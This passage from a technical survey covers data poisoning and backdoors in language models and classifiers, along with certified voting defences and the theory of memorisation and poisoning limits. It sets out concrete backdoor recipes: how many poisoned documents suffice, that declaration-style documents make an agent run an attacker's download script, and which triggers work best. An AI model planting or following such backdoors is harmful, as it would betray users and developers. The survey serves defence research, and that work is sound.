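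Earlier research on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. A larger corpus would then be safer, because the attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens to poison 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion. This reasoning fails if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus.

### A near-constant number of documents

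Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient ratio. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models in total.

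The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a short trigger string. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor counted as working if perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The 13-billion-parameter models were no better protected than the smallest ones, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

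Souly and colleagues got the same result with a different backdoor. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. When they varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. They also fed fully poisoned batches to copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training. At the same learning rate, all three copies learned the backdoor within four batches.

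Poison was less efficient when the experimenters put more of it in each batch. They suspect that for the attack to work, a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, regardless of the amount in each step. If so, limiting the influence of each batch would offer little protection against poison spread thinly over a long training run. They did not test gradient clipping or any other form of robust training as a defence.

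Researchers have not settled why the number of poisoned examples should matter more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poisoned examples. This cannot explain the runs in which models of equal size trained on half or twice the usual text. Another possible explanation comes from Granziol's formula for backdoors in kernel models, in which only the number of poisoned examples matters if the penalty weakens in proportion to $1/n$. However, language models are not kernel models, and nobody varied the penalty in these experiments.

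### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, but the pattern was similar. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests, with poisoned examples in which it complied whenever the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. For a dataset of $n$ examples, $\beta$ of them poisoned, they fitted the formula

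$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, an attack needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to succeed 80% of the time, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The formula only summarises the experiments, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

The experimenters repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate made more difference than the dataset size. With 1,000 examples, cutting the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. This fits the suspicion that gradient clipping helps partly by slowing training, which also slows learning from clean data.

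The number of poisoned examples needed varies a great deal between attacks. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an agent issue hidden tool calls, tested in 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, even where the poison made up 49% of the data. Success rates that high became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The clean data ranged only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a narrower test of dilution than the Llama runs, where the range was hundredfold.

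### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on only these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

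Longer training does not explain this, since the model produced no German when trained for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it produced German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so either could account for the German. The ridge penalty puts more weight on the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the name or the German, are evidence that the task is not responsible, so the weight shifts to the name.

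Suppose the task feature has value 3, because the whole prompt reflects it, and the name feature has value 1. The trait equals 1 in each of the 100 poisoned examples and 0 in the clean ones, and the training loss adds a penalty with coefficient $\lambda = 10$ to the sum of squared errors. An unrelated question that mentions Michael has a task value of 0, so its score depends only on the name's weight.

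| Clean examples of the same task | Weight on the task | Weight on the name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.90 |

The effect occurs in image classifiers as well as with hidden signals in number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier on handwritten digits, some of which were marked with a white patch and mislabelled as 7. It classified other patched digits as 7 in 9.8% of cases. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Unrelated clean data does not have this effect, and general instruction data weakened the backdoor in the language-model tests.

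Developers who add clean data to outnumber poison, as OWASP suggests, therefore cannot assume that more clean data is safer. The risk is greatest when the clean examples closely resemble the poisoned ones. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone may also miss a backdoor that appears when the batch is combined with the rest of the data.

### Clean training after the poison

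Clean data protects a model more when it comes after the poison. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 further steps on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had spread the poison, but they compared only three cases and drew no general rule. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success close to zero.

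They also simulated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero on Pythia. However, these examples train the model against the exact behaviour the attacker planted, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does could not choose them so well.

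Souly and colleagues pretrained models of up to 13 billion parameters and tested only simple behaviours. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the full post-training of a commercial model. Anthropic, which took part in the work, also limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

### Poisoned pretraining of agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder attack through a whole training pipeline. The target was an agent that writes terminal commands. The attacker wanted it to download and run a script from the attacker's website whenever a trigger appeared, and could only place documents in the pretraining corpus.

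The experimenters pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% poison. They then put each model through three stages of clean post-training: supervised fine-tuning on instructions and terminal commands, training on human safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks with checkable answers.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as manuals or notes on software changes, that stated the rule connecting the trigger to the command. Declarations worked much better. The researchers suggest that clean training overwrites a copied response more easily than a belief about which command is right for a situation.

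They also compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual punctuation that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the results for declarations after all post-training, averaged over three seeds, with each prompt run 32 times.

| Parameters | File path, at least one success in 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, at least one success in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
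|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure of about 92% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 tries produced the command. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker who gets many attempts, but a single request triggered the 4-billion-parameter agent only about half the time. Results also varied widely between seeds. For the middle model with the file-path trigger, the 32-try rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

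The attack was much weaker straight after pretraining, when the models had not yet learned the chat format. Supervised fine-tuning raised the 32-try rate for the largest model with the file-path trigger from 30.2% to 92.0%, and the other two stages changed it little. Clean training afterwards is therefore less dependable than the German example suggests. The examples in these three stages did not target the backdoor, as is usual when a developer doesn't know it exists. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

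Inserting 250 documents was not enough for this attack. In five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, the agents never produced the malicious command after post-training. The 0.1% share corresponds to about 500,000 documents. With the rare string and 2,500 documents, the largest model still produced the command for 1.4% of prompts at least once in 32 tries.

Three runs, each with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, gave rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, middle and large models. Each model was trained on a corpus proportional to its size. The rates follow neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the corpus, and one seed per run is too few to determine which of the two matters for agent backdoors.

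### What a constant count implies for voting

Splitting the corpus among several models helps against an attack that depends on the number of poisoned examples, because each model is trained on fewer of them. It would not weaken an attack that depended on the share of poisoned data, since each part would contain the same share as the whole. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested voting among such models, so what follows is inferred from their results.

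Suppose a developer hashes a corpus with 250 poisoned documents into 16 partitions. Each base model then trains on about 16 of them, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. To put 250 in every partition, the attacker needs about 4,000 documents. Wang and Feizi found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where a vote resisted a one-pixel trigger until each model had trained on enough poisoned images. But 4,000 documents of the same length make up less than 0.003% of a 260-billion-token corpus, so voting would force the attacker to supply more documents without making the attack impractical.

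With $k$ models, partition aggregation can certify robustness to at most $k/2$ inserted documents, so covering 250 documents takes at least 500 models. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models leaves each with 520 million, less than a tenth of the smallest corpus in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

If the training text were split evenly among even 16 models of 13 billion parameters each, every model would get 1.25 tokens per parameter instead of 20 and would be much weaker. Giving each model its own 260 billion tokens would take 16 times as much text and computation. Splitting only the fine-tuning data takes less text and computation, because all the base models can start from one pretrained model.

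### Why a vote over classes does not carry over to text

A classifier makes a single choice from a short list, but a language model generates text one token at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. A certificate for the vote on the tenth token is valid only if the first nine are fixed. If poison changes the third token, the base models vote on the tenth using different preceding text, and the certificate no longer applies.

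Voting on whole answers avoids this but splits the vote, because two base models will rarely produce identical text even when their answers mean the same thing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible answers of 100 tokens.

Many of the differences are also harmless. Advice to clean a surface with diluted bleach is equally safe whether it begins with "You" or "To", but advice to mix bleach with ammonia is dangerous under any opening. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two kinds of guarantee:

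- **Stability.** No poisoning within the budget can change any token of the answer. This suits text in which every detail matters, such as the quantities in a chemical procedure.
- **Validity.** No poisoning within the budget can make the model produce an output from a set that the developer has defined as harmful. The wording may change in other ways.

Stability can be certified by having all the base models vote on one token, add the winner to the text, and then vote on the next. If every earlier token is certified, the text so far is the same with or without the poison, so the ordinary voting certificate applies to the next token. The radius for the whole answer is the smallest radius of any of its tokens.

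### Targeted Partition Aggregation

For validity, Ghitu and Wicker propose Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which counts how many votes an attacker would have to move to make a particular token win.

Suppose 50 base models choose the token after "Dilute the bleach with". The word "water" gets 26 votes, "cold" (as in "cold water") gets 24, and "ammonia" gets none. If ties go to "cold", the attacker can change the output by moving a single vote, so the stability certificate covers no changes at all. Making "ammonia" win is much harder:

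1. The attacker first moves two votes from "water" to "ammonia", which makes the count 24, 24 and 2. Taking votes from "cold" at this stage would leave "water" on 26, so "ammonia" would still need that many votes to catch up.
2. The attacker then has to take votes from both leading words, because "ammonia" must overtake each of them. After 15 more moves the count is 17, 16 and 17.

The attacker needs 17 changes to tie "ammonia" with "water", so 16 changes cannot succeed, even if "ammonia" wins ties. The calculation assumes, as in ordinary partition aggregation, that the attacker can control one base model's vote by changing one training example.

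For a longer harmful phrase, the developer goes through the phrase token by token. For each token, the developer gives the base models the prompt and the part of the phrase before that token, then computes how many changes would make the token win. Ghitu and Wicker use the smallest of these numbers as the radius for the phrase. This radius is safe but may understate the number of changes needed, because an attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win at every token.

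The guarantee covers only the outputs on the developer's list. Ruling out one sentence about ammonia doesn't rule out another with the same meaning, and nobody can list every harmful wording. Validity is easier to define where the possible outputs are limited, as when an agent chooses among known tools.

### A test on tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker tested this case with 50,000 examples of agents using 150 software tools. They split the examples into 500 partitions of 100 and used each to fine-tune a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. They counted a valid tool call as harmful if it differed from the one chosen by the models' vote.

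| | Full fine-tuning method | Only the last three layers | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median radius | 249 | 163 | None |
| Correct tool chosen | 67% | 54% | 40% |
| Time per answer on one GPU | 150 seconds | About 25 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

Both versions train small added matrices and leave the model's original weights unchanged. With 500 models the radius cannot exceed 250, so a median of 249 means that nearly all the base models agreed in at least half the test cases. The median radius covers changes to about 0.5% of the fine-tuning data. The radius measures whether the tool call could change, not whether it was right. The vote produced the wrong tool call a third of the time.

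The gain from 40% to 67% shows that 500 models can learn something useful from 100 examples each. But Ghitu and Wicker did not compare the vote with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the test does not show how much partitioning reduced accuracy.

Training and deploying the 500 models took under two hours on one graphics processor. Answering is the larger computational burden, taking 500 times as long as with a single model if one processor runs the models in turn. With enough hardware, running them all in parallel would cut this to about 0.3 seconds. For longer answers, the models also have to wait for one another after every token. Voting on phrases of several tokens takes fewer rounds, but longer phrases differ more between models, which weakens the certificate.

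### Tests on preference training

Ghitu and Wicker also tested longer answers. They used 20 partitions and trained three small chat models on pairs of responses that people had ranked. For validity, the harmful output was an unsafe response recorded in the dataset. The table shows the average number of tokens the certificates covered from the start of an answer.

| Model | Stable tokens, 1 change | Stable tokens, 9 changes | Valid tokens, 1 change | Valid tokens, 9 changes |
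|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 6.14 | 0.50 | 20.78 | 9.21 |
| Gemma2-2B | 5.75 | 0.25 | 20.49 | 8.19 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 6.30 | 0.45 | 25.43 | 8.56 |

The exact wording can almost never be guaranteed beyond the first few tokens, while the certificates against one specific unsafe response cover several times as many tokens. A run-off vote raised the stable length for OLMo-1B at nine changes from 0.50 to 0.80 tokens. Later phrases were sometimes more robust than early ones because the models often ended up giving the same stock refusals. High stability can therefore mean that a model gives the same unhelpful answer whatever the training data.

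The final test used a real attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate with 20 partitions could cover. The poisoned data trained the model to bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, in response to a trigger phrase. Attack success was how much more often the subject appeared than with a model trained on clean data. Ghitu and Wicker tried four subjects on each model at two levels of output randomness, and voting reduced attack success in every case. It fell from 48.9% to 5.73% for OLMo-1B and Tesla, and from 40.5% to 2.9% for Qwen1.5-4B and immigration.

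This test did include a single model trained on all the preference data. It compared that model with the vote on attack success and on how often the subject came up without the trigger, but not on the quality of their answers. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each base model for 250, which kept the total computation equal. Some of the protection may come from the shorter training, since a model that learns less from the data also learns less from the poison.

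All these guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. The base models in each vote start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could be in all of them. An attack like Hu and colleagues' could then control every base model's vote without changing any fine-tuning examples, and the certificate would still be correct about the data it covers.

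## The cost in clean accuracy and the limits of any defence

Limiting the influence of each training example usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Part of the drop comes from the particular method, for example from the bias that a strong penalty adds. Another part would remain under any method, because some correct predictions depend on one or a few training examples. Suppose a training set contains a single photograph of a rare bird, and the model recognises other birds of that species only because of it. A certificate against one deletion would prove that the model gives the same answer without the photograph, so no model can have both that certificate and a correct answer that depends on the photograph.

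### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that lone examples like this matter so much that an accurate model has to memorise them. Memorisation here means an example's influence on the model's answer to that same example. For a training procedure $A$, a dataset $S$ and the example $(x_i, y_i)$, it is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = P\big(h(x_i)=y_i \mid h \text{ trained on } S\big) - P\big(h(x_i)=y_i \mid h \text{ trained on } S \text{ without } i\big)$$

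The argument has five premises:

1. Each class is a mixture of many kinds of example. Pictures of birds, for instance, differ in species, viewpoint and background.
2. A few kinds are common, but the many rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data. This is the long tail.
3. The training procedure doesn't know in advance how frequent each kind is, and often can't label a kind correctly until it has seen at least one example.
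4. In a dataset of $n$ examples, many kinds appear exactly once. If such a kind has a frequency of about $1/n$, memorising its one example corrects the answer on about one future input in $n$. If the kind is far rarer, memorising it gains almost nothing.
5. A single example doesn't reveal how frequent its kind is.

Because the training procedure cannot distinguish useful lone examples from the rest, it must either memorise them all or lose accuracy on the useful ones. If it memorises them all, it also memorises any poisoned point that resembles nothing else in the data.

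Feldman turns this into a theorem. When all labels are correct, the expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least $\tau_1$ for every lone example that the model gets wrong, where

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. The ratio is the average frequency of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Suppose that for every kind with frequency $1/n$ there are ten with frequency $1/(100n)$. A kind with frequency $1/n$ appears exactly once with a probability of about 37%, and one of the rarer kinds with a probability of about 1%. About 79% of the kinds that appear once are then the more frequent ones, although the rarer kinds outnumber them ten to one, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.79/n$.

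In Feldman's example, a dataset of 50,000 examples comes from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, a model that ignores lone examples still labels a tenth of them correctly by chance. Its error is about $0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.9$, or 7 percentage points, above the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

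Differential privacy limits memorisation directly. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, training on an example can raise the chance of labelling it correctly from 10% to at most 27%. Feldman cites 2017 results by Papernot and colleagues in which private models reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy.

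The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a mislabelled example is the only one of its kind, its label is still the best evidence the procedure has, so memorising it is the right policy on average. If the dataset contains many similar examples with correct labels, the procedure can infer the right label from those, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. Ignoring a flipped label therefore reduces accuracy more in sparse regions of the data than in well-populated ones, where it has little effect.

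The theorem requires the model's answer on one example to carry over to others of the same kind. Feldman shows that this holds for nearest-neighbour methods on well-separated data and for some linear classifiers, and considers it likely for neural networks.

### Measuring memorisation

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets of the data, then compared the models trained with a given example to those trained without it. This avoided removing each example in turn and retraining, which would have taken millions of runs.

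On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The most heavily memorised images were a mixture of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and mislabelled examples.

The theory also predicts that many test images depend on a single training image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

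| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72.14% to 45.38%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.54 points, from 76.06% to 73.52%, and the affected images accounted for 2.38 of those points. The removed images therefore helped almost entirely with a few particular test images, as the theory predicts.

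Some of this benefit is an artefact of how people built the datasets. The strongest pairs, with an influence above 0.4, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Such images are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes.

But not all memorisation helps. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, notes that a model is likely to memorise every tail example, though many have no significant effect on any test example. In Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 experiments, 18,099 training images had a memorisation value above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them clearly helped with a test image. The test set has only 10,000 images, so some of the others might help with inputs it doesn't include. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that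 memorising errors can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. It also notes that it is unclear how well the theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that regularisation could make a network worse at fitting random labels with little effect on its accuracy when trained on true labels, which seemed to contradict the theory. Feldman replies that almost all of these networks still fitted their true training labels nearly perfectly, so they were memorising. In the two cases where regularisation prevented a near-perfect fit, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

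Memorising may also help with test inputs that don't closely match a training example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples help a model with new combinations of rare features. If so, a defence that suppresses lone examples would reduce clean accuracy more than Feldman and Zhang's pairs indicate.

### Which groups lose the most accuracy

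In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that private training lowers accuracy most for groups that are poorly represented in the data. Feldman's theory offers an explanation. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 examples from one group and 1,000 from another, and each group's examples come from 1,000 equally common kinds. In the larger group, each kind appears nine times on average, and only about one in 900 appears exactly once. In the smaller group, 37% do. A method that ignores examples that are the only one of their kind could lower accuracy by up to 37 points for the smaller group and about 0.1 points for the larger one. Overall accuracy would fall by less than 4 points, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss most of the harm.

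Feldman describes related results by Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot on image datasets, where the images that private models get wrong and ordinary models get right are outliers or unusual examples of their class. Feldman cites findings that compressing a model, which limits its capacity to memorise, also does more harm to less frequent groups.

Feldman and Zhang explain that a group's loss of accuracy depends on both how many examples it has and how much they vary. If the 1,000 examples in the smaller group came from only 50 kinds, each kind would appear about 20 times and the group would lose almost no accuracy. Collecting more data from a varied group would reduce its loss for the same reason.

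### Accuracy under voting on ImageNet

Partition aggregation suppresses lone examples. If only one training image shows a rare kind of object, only one base model learns from it, and the others outvote that model. Each base model also has less data on common kinds of object. Wang and Feizi measured the combined effect on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is how often the model's first choice is correct, and top-10 and top-100 accuracy are how often the correct label is among its first 10 or 100 choices.

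| Models | Top-1, vote | Top-1, one base model | Top-10, vote | Top-100, vote | Top-100, one base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 83.71% | 97.03% | 97.03% |
| 3 | 35.92% | 32.88% | 69.78% | 92.70% | 90.92% |
| 7 | 25.96% | 18.56% | 59.61% | 88.72% | 81.20% |
| 16 | 18.29% | 10.93% | 48.42% | 83.17% | 72.27% |

With three models, a certificate can cover at most one inserted or deleted image out of nearly 1.3 million, and top-1 accuracy falls by more than 16 points. With sixteen models, it can cover at most eight changes, and accuracy falls by 34 points.

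Wang and Feizi treat top-100 accuracy as a stand-in for an easier task and call the losses there fairly marginal. The loss looks larger when measured in errors, because with 16 models the top-100 error rate rises more than fivefold, from about 3% to 17%.

The base models were also narrower than the single model, which could have lowered their accuracy. For the vote of four, whose models were half as wide, most of the loss probably came from splitting the data. A single model of that width, trained on all the data, had a top-1 accuracy of 50.72%, while the vote of four reached only 32.06%. No such comparison is available for the vote of 16, which used still narrower models.

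Wang and Feizi derive a rule of thumb from these results. If a model needs $n$ examples to reach the accuracy that the developer wants, and the dataset has $N$, the number of partitions should not exceed about

$$k_{\max} \approx \frac{N}{n}$$

They call this the data-to-complexity ratio. One third of ImageNet is just enough for a top-100 accuracy of 90%, so the rule allows three partitions. One seventh is enough for 80%, so it allows seven. The developer can estimate $n$ with little compute by training single models on small fractions of the data.

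The rule is cautious because a vote is usually more accurate than its members. With sixteen models, accuracy still exceeded 80%, although the rule allowed only seven. Voting compensated for much weaker base models on MNIST, but on ImageNet it added little where accuracy was already high, so Wang and Feizi advise developers not to rely on voting to compensate for weak base models.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

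The same ratio appears in a proposed limit on every defence. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and may insert and delete training examples. For a given input, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which a learner can predict the right label with some fixed probability. They conjecture that no defence trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than a constant times $N/n$ poisoned ones, and that beyond this an attacker can make the defence no better than a random guess on that input.

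In a task with 1,000 equally common inputs whose labels are unrelated and come from a long list, a learner can only know an input's label by having seen it. A random sample of about 700 examples includes a given input half the time, so the learner needs $n \approx 700$ to succeed half the time. A training set of $N = 50{,}000$ contains about 50 copies of each input, and an attacker who deletes those 50 leaves the learner to guess. That number of deletions is of the same order of magnitude as $N/n$, which is about 71. If the training set had only 1,000 examples, the input would appear once on average, and one deletion would usually be enough.

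Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for this kind of task and for two others. In the first, the learner can already sort inputs into $k$ clusters, one for each class, and only has to learn which class each cluster represents. The learner needs about $k$ examples, and an attacker can defeat it by poisoning a share of the training set on the order of $1/k$. This is consistent with Levine and Feizi's test on two clusters of handwritten digits, in which the learner tolerated flips of nearly half the labels. In the second, each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. The proofs exclude learners that ignore the training data, such as one that always gives the same answer.

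A more general argument supports the conjecture without proving it. Suppose the right answer for an input depends on which of two distributions the data came from, and the probability of any event differs between them by at most $\Delta$. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\Delta$ clean examples to tell the two apart with fixed confidence. An attacker can make a dataset of $N$ examples from one distribution look exactly like data from the other by changing $\Delta N$ examples on average. If $\Delta = 0.01$, the learner needs at least on the order of 100 clean examples, and the attacker can succeed by changing an average of 1% of the dataset.

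If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is optimal up to a constant. Suppose the best learner needs 1,000 examples to give the right answer 75% of the time and its most common wrong answer 15% of the time. A dataset of 50,000 is enough to train 50 such models. The right answer's expected lead is then 60% of the votes, or 30 votes, so the prediction is certified against about 15 changes to the dataset. Doubling the dataset doubles this number, and if the conjecture holds, the number of changes another defence can tolerate cannot grow faster than in proportion to $N/n$. But the constant is unknown, so another method might still tolerate several times as much poison.

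This result suggests that developers can make voting more robust by finding base models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried stronger image augmentation, which let base models match the earlier accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third on the traffic signs. The researchers could then use more partitions, which roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples tolerated on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy. Augmentation may not explain the whole gain, because the new models also trained for at least three times as many epochs, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate.

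### Attacks on overall accuracy

The conjecture concerns one test input at a time, which suits targeted poisoning. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, object that it can overstate the power of indiscriminate attacks. Like ordinary certified accuracy, it does not account for an indiscriminate attacker having to use the same poison for every test input. The conjecture also lets the attacker delete clean examples, which outsiders often cannot do.

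As evidence, Suya and colleagues compare certificates with real attacks. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of a 500-model vote is zero against 250 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data. The strongest indiscriminate attack they cite reduced an undefended network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%, with 3% poisoning. On MNIST, certified accuracy with 1,200 partitions falls to zero at 1% poisoning, but an attack with 3% poisoning lowered an undefended network's accuracy from over 99% to about 90%.

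These comparisons are weaker evidence against the conjecture than they appear. By design, a voting certificate's certified accuracy falls to zero when the number of poisoned examples reaches half the number of models. The comparisons use exactly that many: 250 examples for 500 models on CIFAR-10, and 600 examples (1% of the dataset) for 1,200 models on MNIST. Stronger attacks may also exist, though Suya and colleagues think it unlikely that any could reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero with 0.5% poison.

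They also point out that $n$ does not account for how extreme the poisoned inputs may be. With 3% poison, the best attacks raised a linear classifier's error on handwritten 1s and 7s by 2.4 points. In a hypothetical test that allowed poisoned pixels up to ten times the normal maximum, the error rose by 15.6 points. The clean data, and therefore $n$, were the same in both cases. However, the classifier had no defence, and clipping pixels to their normal range would have removed the advantage of the larger values. The result shows that $n$ cannot predict how much damage an attack does to a particular model, but it does not refute a limit on what the best defence can achieve.

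### The lowest possible error under targeted poisoning

Other theoretical work examines how low the error can be when the attacker may alter a share $\eta$ of the training examples. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025), the attacker sees the training data and the test example before choosing what to alter. The learner tries to do as well as the best rule in some class, such as all linear classifiers. The VC dimension $d$ measures the complexity of the class. It is the largest number of inputs that the class's rules can label in every possible combination. Linear classifiers with nine features and an adjustable threshold have $d = 10$.

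Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2022 that if some rule in the class is always right, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is of order $d\eta$. Chornomaz and colleagues solved the harder case in which even the best rule makes mistakes, for instance because the labels are noisy. In that case, the unavoidable excess over the best rule's error is about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $d = 10$ and one example in 10,000 altered, $d\eta$ is 0.1% and $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is 3.2%, so the same amount of poison does much more damage when the labels are noisy.

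These rates describe how the error grows, but the proofs do not determine its size. For these values of $d$ and $\eta$, the proven lower bound on the excess error is about 0.09%, and the upper bound is above 100%. More data does not remove the problem if the attacker's share stays the same. For every learner, there is a fixed data distribution on which the excess error stays at order $\sqrt{d\eta}$ or higher for infinitely many dataset sizes.

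### Why randomness helps

Hanneke and colleagues also showed that when the labels are noisy, an attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100% with very little poison. For example, suppose the training set records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the learner predicts that the next toss will match the majority. Without poison, it is wrong half the time. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the result of the next toss and can alter 100 records, or 1%, can nearly always make the majority differ from that result, which raises the error to about 98%.

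A learner can prevent this by taking the majority of about 100 records drawn at random. On average, the sample contains one altered record, which rarely decides the majority. The error rises to about 58%. In general, a random sample of about $1/\eta$ records keeps the excess error at order $\sqrt{\eta}$.

For a class of $m$ rules, Chornomaz and colleagues use a technique from differential privacy. The learner chooses a rule at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-tL}$, where $L$ is the rule's error on the training data and $t$ controls how strongly the learner favours accurate rules. Clean accuracy and robustness pull $t$ in opposite directions:

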